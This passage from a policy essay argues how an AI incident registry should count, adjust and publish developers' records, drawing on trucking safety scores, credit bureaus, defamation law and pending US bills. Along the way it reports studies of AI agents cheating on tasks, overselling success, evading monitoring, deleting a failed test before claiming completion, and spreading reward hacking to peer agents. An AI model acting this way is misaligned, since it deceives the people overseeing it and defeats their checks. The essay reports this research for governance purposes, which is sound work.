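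More data would not fix the other error in the comparison, which is unequal detection. If 80% of A's incidents come to light and only 30% of B's do, the true rates are 4 / 0.8 = 5 for A and 3 / 0.3 = 10 for B. B is twice as dangerous, but a registry with 17 times as much data would still show A as worse, with greater statistical confidence.

### The penalty for looking hard

Detection rates could easily differ by this much. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The paper's own study audited 1,518 runs individually and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs under ordinary instructions. Closer inspection can't explain the whole gap, because the models and conditions differed and the 37.1% covers only successful runs, while the 0.3% covers all logs. It probably explains some of the gap, since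 the groups that search with software expect to miss cases. AISI calls its cheating counts lower bounds, and NIST describes its figures as what its current tool detected, "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

A registry that ranked developers by recorded incidents would therefore penalize them for monitoring their agents. Anthropic found its 20 visa applications because it widened its reviews, and it would have ranked lower as a result. The easiest way for a developer to improve its rank would be to monitor its agents less.

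**Exposure reports.** Developers should report how much their agents were used, and in what kind of work. Suppose A and B split their figures by what the agents had permission to do:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that can only read and draft | 0 incidents in 20 million hours | 6 in 270 million (2.2 per 100 million) |
| Agents that can delete, buy or send | 4 in 80 million (5 per 100 million) | 3 in 30 million (10 per 100 million) |
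| All agents | 4 in 100 million (4 per 100 million) | 9 in 300 million (3 per 100 million) |

B has the higher recorded rate in both kinds of work but the lower rate overall, because 90% of its use is in the safer kind. A hospital that wants an agent to update patient records should ignore the overall rates in the bottom row.

Hours are an imperfect unit because a new model that does the same tasks in half the time, with the same number of incidents, has twice the incident rate per hour. Developers should also report the number of completed tasks. An auditor should check both figures against billing or server records, because a developer can lower its rate by overstating how much its models are used.

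*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) shows that misbehaviour can be measured as a rate with a known denominator. It examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work. Severe cases of overselling success appeared in about 2% of sessions, as did severe cases of evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then declared the conversion complete. In a sample this size, chance would typically move a 2% rate by only about 0.3 percentage points either way. The sample is large enough because the behaviour is fairly common. An event that happens four times in 100 million hours would almost certainly not appear in 8,600 sessions.

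**Credit for self-detection.** The registry could give less weight to incidents that a developer finds itself. Suppose A's staff found all four of its incidents, while B's staff found three of its nine and outsiders found the other six. If self-detected incidents count half, A's rate falls to 2 and B's to 2.5, so A looks safer. If they are discounted by 20% instead, A's rate is 3.2 and B's is 2.8, so B still looks safer. The order changes at a discount of one third, and the data give no basis for choosing a discount above or below that.

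A discount would also reward a company for claiming it found an incident before the victim complained. It would be better for auditors to plant events at each company, measure the share it catches, and correct its incident rate accordingly. If auditors planted 50 events at each company, and A caught 40 and B caught 15, the corrected rates would be 5 and 10. This removes the penalty for looking for incidents, at least for the kinds of event the auditors planted, but B's true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 7 times A's.

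**Counts by who found the incident.** A simpler remedy is to publish separate counts of the incidents found by the developer, by auditors and by everyone else. A developer can't raise the last count by monitoring itself more closely. In the example, outsiders found none of A's incidents and six of B's. This is some evidence that A is safer, but chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 18% of the time.

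Outsiders' counts are also biased, because journalists and researchers watch famous companies more closely and can't see what happens inside any company. I would not use these counts to rank developers either. But the three counts are facts readers can check, while a discount adds someone's opinion to the number.

### How the US scores trucking companies

The US government has been scoring companies on sparse safety records for years. FMCSA, which runs DataQs, uses its Safety Measurement System to decide which of several hundred thousand trucking and bus companies, or carriers, to warn or investigate. GAO's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how the agency built the scores:

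1. Take a carrier's violations from the past two years and weight each by severity and age. Reckless driving had a severity weight of 10 and unlawful parking a weight of 1.
2. Divide the total by exposure. For vehicle maintenance that means the number of relevant inspections, and for unsafe driving the number of vehicles, adjusted for mileage.
3. Drop carriers with too little data.
4. Group the rest with carriers that have a similar number of inspections or crashes, and rank each group from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst.

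A carrier above a set threshold, such as 65 for unsafe driving, could expect a warning letter or an investigation.

GAO tested the method on about 315,000 carriers. It calculated scores from two years of records, then checked which carriers had crashes in the following 18 months. There were about 120,000 crashes, far more outcomes than an AI registry is likely to have, and the results were still poor. For 593 of the roughly 750 regulations, fewer than 1% of carriers had a violation, too few to show whether violations predicted crashes. Only two regulations had a substantial and reliable relationship with crash risk in every test.

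Most carriers were also too small to compare. About two-thirds had fewer than four vehicles, and inspectors saw many of them only rarely. If every carrier had a 10% chance of failing each inspection, then after three inspections 27% of carriers would have a recorded failure rate of 33% or more, and the rest would have a perfect record. After 300 inspections, nearly all would have a rate between 7% and 13%. A ranking of these equally safe carriers would put small ones at both the top and the bottom. Comparing small carriers only with each other doesn't help much, because their order within the group is still mostly luck.

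GAO found that many carriers FMCSA had labelled high risk did not go on to crash. Scoring only carriers with more data identified the dangerous ones better, but left more carriers without a score.

The scores did have benefits. Safety+Health's *CSA* reports that an FMCSA-funded study published the same week found the program better than its predecessor at identifying at-risk carriers. Industry representatives told GAO that carriers had become more engaged with safety. A flawed score can still help an agency decide where to send investigators, which requires much less accuracy than helping a customer judge which of two companies is safer.

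FMCSA has spent much of the time since then trying to improve the method. It considered item response theory, a more complex statistical model from educational testing, but dropped it, according to FCCR's *FMCSA Drops IRT in Proposed Changes in Identifying Unsafe Motor Carriers*. In February 2023 it instead proposed seven changes, including simpler severity weights of 1 or 2, more emphasis on recent violations, and percentiles that adjust gradually to a carrier's amount of data rather than relying on fixed groups (FMCSA, 2024). The overhaul would also consolidate 973 violations into 116, according to FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026*.

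Combining rarely violated rules gives each category more data, but it doesn't increase the number of inspections a two-truck company gets. The overhaul has also been slow. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), revised in June, still uses the old categories more than 12 years after GAO's report.

An AI registry would have the small carriers' problem even with very large companies. Developer A has 100 million agent-hours, but the precision of its incident rate depends mainly on the number of incidents, which is only four.

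### Giving every model the same test

Giving every developer's AI the same test avoids many of these problems because the examiner controls the exposure and looks for failures the same way each time. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One, described in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

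The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The table combines results from Gray Swan's page with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article.

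| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A developer can't improve these figures by keeping quiet about failures or by having fewer customers. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers.

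The large gaps are convincing. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2. The choice of a single scenario could therefore explain the difference between Fable and Astra, but not the difference between Fable and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is equivalent to always cheating in about 15 more scenarios.

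The registry covers developers, though, and these results are for individual models. Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Their simple average of about 30% doesn't describe any of them, and a weighted average would require figures on how much people use each one. A hospital should look up the result for the model it plans to buy.

Tests run under equal conditions can also be unrealistic. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that does well when tested as a single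 agent could therefore do badly in a hospital that runs dozens of agents together.

The examiner can miss cheating too. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable, and so builds detectable opportunities to cheat into the tasks. Using the same judge for every model is fair only if the judge misses the same share of each model's cheating. Otherwise, a model that hides its cheating well would get a better result than it deserves.

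A test of the model also can't measure how the company behaves. The false murder tip, for example, resulted partly from Anthropic's instructions and went unnoticed because of how the company reviewed its logs. If a developer's models test well but outsiders keep finding incidents, likely explanations include loose permissions and poor monitoring, so an auditor could start by checking those.

### A score, a grade or a plain file

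The registry could publish a single combined score, a grade that sorts developers into a few bands, or a plain file that shows the records, exposure and test results side by side.

A score is the easiest to use but the hardest to justify, because someone has to decide how much an unwanted egg purchase should count relative to a deleted database, and how much a good test result should offset either. Credit scoring companies can choose the weights that best predict defaults. With so few severe AI incidents, the weights would mostly be guesses, and small changes to them could change how developers rank.

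A grade depends on the same weights and adds cutoffs. If the bands were fewer than 2 incidents per 100 million agent-hours, 2 to 5, and more than 5, the 95% intervals for developers A and B would each overlap all three. Grades make more sense for things an examiner can check directly, such as whether a developer reports its exposure, keeps its logs and lets auditors search them. Those grades would reward openness but would not be presented as a measure of danger.

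The registry should publish the plain file, with uncertainty intervals next to the rates and separate counts by type of work and by who found each incident. This is less convenient than a single number, and a busy buyer may just count the entries. Insurers will also turn the file into a number, because they have to set a price. But they can choose weights that suit their own policies, and they lose money if they choose badly.

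Credit reporting already divides the work in a similar way. The bureaus keep the files, and FICO supplies scoring models that lenders can check against their own losses. Trucking moved towards publishing records without scores in 2015, when Congress ordered FMCSA, the federal trucking safety regulator, to take freight carriers' safety percentiles off its public website but leave their inspection and crash records available.

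The registry's operator could still calculate rates privately to decide which developer to audit first. FMCSA used its scores in a similar way when GAO reviewed them. The agency could send an investigator to a carrier because of a bad percentile, but it needed an on-site inspection before it could declare the carrier unfit.

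## Who could run the registry and what law would bind it

Elizabeth Smith can make a credit bureau investigate an error because the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives consumers that right. The Act defines a consumer as an individual, so an AI developer would have no such right against a registry modelled on a bureau. The FTC's *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011) describes the law as regulating agencies that compile information about consumers. Companies count as "persons" under the Act, according to commentary from the FDIC, the US bank-deposit insurer. A company can therefore have duties under it, as Smith's bank does when it reports her payments.

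The Act also protects the bureaus. Smith generally can't sue one for defamation over her credit report unless it acted with malice or meant to injure her. In return, bureaus have to take care and investigate disputes. An AI registry would start without those duties or that protection.

### What happens when a business report is wrong

The Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't cover credit reports on businesses, so a business harmed by a false report has to rely on other law, such as defamation. Dun & Bradstreet wrongly reported that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont building firm, was bankrupt, and the firm's defamation suit reached the Supreme Court as *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985).

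Dun & Bradstreet had hired a 17-year-old student to review bankruptcy filings. In 1976 the student attributed a former employee's filing to Greenmoss, and Dun & Bradstreet sent the report to five subscribers without its usual check with the company. Greenmoss's president learned of the report from the company's bank while discussing a loan. Dun & Bradstreet sent the subscribers a correction about a week later but refused to tell Greenmoss who they were. A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages.

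Presumed damages are those a plaintiff can collect without proving a loss. In 1974 the Supreme Court limited them, along with punitive damages, to cases where the publisher knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In 1985 it decided, by five votes to four, that this limit did not protect Dun & Bradstreet, because the report did not involve a matter of public concern. The lead opinion stressed that only five subscribers had received the report and that they had agreed to keep it confidential.

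An AI registry would probably get the protection that Dun & Bradstreet lacked, since the public has an obvious interest in whether widely used AI systems are safe. A leading developer might also count as a public figure, in which case it would have to prove a knowing or reckless falsehood to win any damages. But a confidential report to a few insurers looks much more like the one in Greenmoss. Keeping records private, which many developers would prefer, could therefore increase the operator's legal risk.

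A small start-up could still win compensation for real losses if the operator had been careless. The operator should show each entry to the company it describes before publishing it, which Dun & Bradstreet did not do. With a few dozen developers, this would cost very little.

A registry whose staff corrected and summarised reports could be more exposed to lawsuits than one that posted every report unread. Federal law generally protects websites from liability for publishing other people's words, but not for what their own staff write.

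In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Dun & Bradstreet of failing to give businesses a clear and reliable way to fix errors in their files. The company also sold businesses a product called CreditBuilder, which was supposed to improve their files by adding good payment records, but the company often rejected the records they submitted. The FTC relied on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. Its order became final in 2022 and requires Dun & Bradstreet to investigate errors that businesses report, free of charge. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $5.7 million to settle claims that it had violated the order.

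This order binds only Dun & Bradstreet. The FTC has little authority over genuine nonprofits, so it might not be able to bring a similar case against an AI registry. Developers' right to dispute records would have to come from a contract with the operator or from a new law.

### Four possible operators

| | Government agency | Industry body | Independent nonprofit | Commercial bureau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
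| Power to compel reports | Yes, if a law provides it | Over members, who can leave | None without a law or contract | None, but its customers can insist |
| Independence | From developers, but not from politicians | Weak | Good if no developer controls its funding | Good only if it sells nothing to developers |
| Funding | Taxes | Members' fees | Grants, or a levy set by law | Fees from buyers and insurers |
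| Confidentiality | Needs an exemption from freedom-of-information law | By contract, subject to court orders | By contract, subject to court orders | By contract, subject to court orders |
| Exposure to lawsuits | Developers can challenge its decisions; federal agencies are immune to defamation claims | Defamation and antitrust | Defamation, often with little money for lawyers | Defamation and consumer-protection enforcement |

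Of these, only a government agency could readily get the power to demand reports and investigate them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It could do so even though it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the break-in. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants mandatory reporting with the power to investigate.

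But an agency's priorities can change with its leadership, as the CFPB's did when it withdrew its guidance on matching names. A registry that stopped enforcing its rules after an election would be of little use to an insurer that needs to build a ten-year record.

An industry body could probably start fastest, because its members already have the incident records, but it would struggle to cover anyone else. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Someone running such a model on their own computer would not belong to a developers' association. This is a good reason for the registry to take reports from independent researchers, whoever runs it.

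A nonprofit can be independent of both developers and politicians, but it needs a reliable income. The nonprofit MITRE runs the CVE list of software vulnerabilities largely on US government money. In April 2025 its contract came within a day of expiring before the government extended it, which alarmed the many security teams that depend on the list.

The best arrangement would probably have a government agency require developers to report and an independent nonprofit check, match and publish the records. The law would protect the nonprofit from lawsuits over honest mistakes, much as it protects credit bureaus, if the nonprofit followed careful procedures and offered a fair way to dispute records.

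A levy on developers could pay for the registry. If the nonprofit employed 30 people at $200,000 each, it would need $6 million a year, or an average of $200,000 from each of 30 developers. That is less than the $300,000 that Brundage and colleagues give as the low-end cost of one limited audit. Larger developers should pay more, and the levy should be set by law so that no developer could cut the registry's budget after a bad entry.

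### Conflicts of interest

The CreditBuilder case shows why a registry shouldn't sell developers anything that promises to improve their files. An operator that earned money this way would profit from bad records and from making them hard to correct.

An operator that sells security products has a less obvious conflict of interest. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they acknowledge that this could affect which records they collect and how they label them. A frightening catalog could help sell those products even if every entry were true.

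The authors took some steps to limit the problem. They prepared a package with the data and code for checking their statistics. They also left the performance of safety controls out of those statistics, because the sources for 390 of the 487 records didn't include it. A security company would have had an obvious interest in that figure. The authors also planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not operating when they froze the data.

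A research catalog can reasonably publish with a disclosure like this, but a registry that affects whether companies can get insurance should have the independent process working before it publishes its first file. The registry's operator should also be barred from selling security products, audits or advice to the companies it covers.

### Why lenders share their records

Smith's bank reports her payments voluntarily, largely because it wants to see what other banks know about its applicants. Suppose 1,000 strangers apply for loans, and 50 of them have already stopped paying another lender. If each of those 50 would cost the bank $5,000, seeing their records saves it $250,000.

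Under the contributors-only rule in the model that Gibbs and colleagues review, the bank would lose that benefit if it stopped reporting.

Developers could also learn a lot from each other. Matias and Zhang recount that after OpenAI's failed security test in the summer of 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Some flaws affect many companies' models at once.

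But a developer doesn't need its competitors' records every time it takes on a customer, and it can read a public registry without contributing. It would also be supplying bad news about itself.

In the earlier example, a developer facing a $10 million cost of disclosure and a $1 million penalty for concealment would report only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 91%. If a developer caught hiding an incident would also lose access to a technical pool worth $5 million to it, the threshold would fall to 10 / (10 + 1 + 5), or about 63%. That is an improvement, but a company confident that nobody would find out still wouldn't report.

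Careful developers have another reason to take part. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, even the most responsible company will be blamed for harm caused by the least responsible one. Careless developers have a reason to stay out, since the statistics would distinguish them from careful ones. Hospitals and insurers could press both to join by refusing to deal with any developer that had no file. Lenders' experience suggests that access to the pool can reward participation, but for AI developers it would have to supplement a legal duty to report.

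### What developers share already

In 2025 the large developers in the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Each member gets warnings from the others, somewhat like lenders that share borrowers' records through a credit bureau. But the exchange is confidential and doesn't compile a record of each company, so a hospital can't use it to check a developer's safety record and a victim can't use it to correct a developer's account of an incident.

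Reports from outsiders often go no further than the company that receives them. *FLARE-AI* compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Eight coordinated with other organisations and nine allowed public disclosure, but only three let people report anonymously. The paper also presents a form that can send one report to several developers and databases. The registry could use this form to collect reports, but would have to match, check and correct them itself.

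Developers also notify victims directly, with mixed results. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company took a month to tell the government, according to Fischer and Presta, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A registry could at least keep a list of the right people to contact.

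### Who should see what

The law that limits who can see Smith's credit report also sets conditions on those who can. An employer, for example, must get the applicant's consent and certify that it won't use the report illegally, according to the Congressional Research Service. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it must provide a copy. Consumers can also see everything in their own reports, including the sources.

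An AI developer has a weaker claim to privacy than Smith does, and publishing its record lets victims and researchers spot what is wrong or missing. The registry should therefore publish most of each file and restrict only the parts that could cause harm or reveal real business secrets.

| Who can see it | What they can see | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Products, dates, short descriptions, severity ratings, audit findings, disputes, approximate use | Outsiders can find errors and compare records |
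| Buyers and insurers, under terms | Detailed causes and fixes, edited logs, precise use figures | They need these to plan or set prices, but competitors could exploit them |
| Regulators only | Unfixed security flaws, weapons-related test material, victims' personal details | Wider access could directly harm people |

Buyers and insurers would state their purpose, agree not to share the material, and tell the developer if the material counted against it. The registry should log everyone who receives restricted material and let the developer see the log. With such a log, Greenmoss could have contacted the five subscribers itself.

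If only regulators can see a record, the public file should still show that the record exists and when the operator will review the restriction. An unfixed flaw might justify secrecy for 90 days, with an extension if the developer could show that the fix needed longer. Without these limits, developers could label embarrassing incidents as security matters and hide them indefinitely.

The operator shouldn't promise more confidentiality than the law allows. Credit bureaus can release a credit report in response to a court order or a federal grand jury's subpoena, and a private registry would also have to comply with valid orders. Developers already have reason to worry that plaintiffs will use a candid report against them, and prosecutors could do the same. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Justice Department said it would "investigate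 and prosecute" misconduct involving AI.

### Antitrust risk

Competitors that share information can also face accusations of collusion. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

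A registry of past incidents carries much less antitrust risk than an agreement among developers to slow down. US courts usually judge exchanges of information by their effects on competition. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to share lists of customers who were behind on their bills, which is close to what lenders do through a credit bureau. Competitors could learn very little about future prices from an account of how an agent deleted a database.

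Some of the other information the registry needs is more sensitive. Agent-hours, for instance, are close to sales figures, so the operator should publish them in broad bands, perhaps six months late. A band of 100 to 200 million hours would make an incident rate uncertain by a factor of two. That would matter little for a developer with four incidents, because chance alone already makes its rate uncertain by a factor of about nine.

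Developers also shouldn't decide together whether a competitor's record justifies refusing to do business with it, because a joint refusal could be an illegal boycott. Each buyer or insurer should decide for itself.

Congress could exempt the sharing of safety information from antitrust law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Latta proposed in June, would protect companies that exchange information "exclusively" to reduce certain AI security risks. These include help with making weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. Any other use of the information would have to be insubstantial, and a company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it qualified.

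The wording fits a confidential exchange between security teams fairly well, but it would be hard for a registry to qualify if insurers used it to set prices. Many ordinary incidents, such as the Replit deletion, also might not count as covered risks.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question on the subject in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That approach seems right for a registry. Its operator could ask the Justice Department to review the rules before the registry opens. A favourable answer wouldn't prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers', but it would help show that the developers had acted in good faith.

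The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already offers narrower protection to companies that share technical signs of cyberattacks and ways to defend against them. It would cover some details of the Hugging Face break-in but not an audit of a developer's release policy. The act is due to expire on December 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

### What Washington is building

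H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, comes closest to proposing a federal registry. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced it on June 18, 2026. It would direct NIST, in consultation with CISA, to set up a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking AI flaws, with common definitions and a national database, according to a summary from the House Science Committee Republicans. NIST could adapt an existing database instead of building one. PolicySoup's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* lists the bill as still in committee.

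A similar 2024 bill got slightly further. The House Science Committee approved it by voice vote five days after it was introduced, but Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* lists no later action. H.R. 9333 will lapse too unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Even if H.R. 9333 passed, developers could still decline to report, which is the main problem. Another bill, H.R. 9477, would require certain developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous incidents within seven days of learning of them. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* gives the maximum penalty as $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a separate offence. A developer that failed to report for 30 days could therefore be fined about $60 million, a much stronger incentive than California's $1 million per violation. But the bill would also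 protect the reports from public disclosure, so buyers and insurers would need another source.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Bloomberg Government that a sweeping reporting requirement would burden companies and might not produce useful information. He prefers to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. That is a reasonable limit on what the law should compel, but buyers would still need voluntary reports and audits to cover the rest.

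The White House has moved faster than Congress. In October 2026, its Super Intelligence Force ordered developers to report incidents but specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It also adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Counted from that meeting, the period ends on February 12, 2027.

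The force met again on November 12 and discussed possible approaches to standards for how developers report safety incidents, according to EconoTimes, relaying Reuters. The force had not adopted a rule or created any legal protection for companies that report, and it remains unclear whether anyone outside the government would see their reports.
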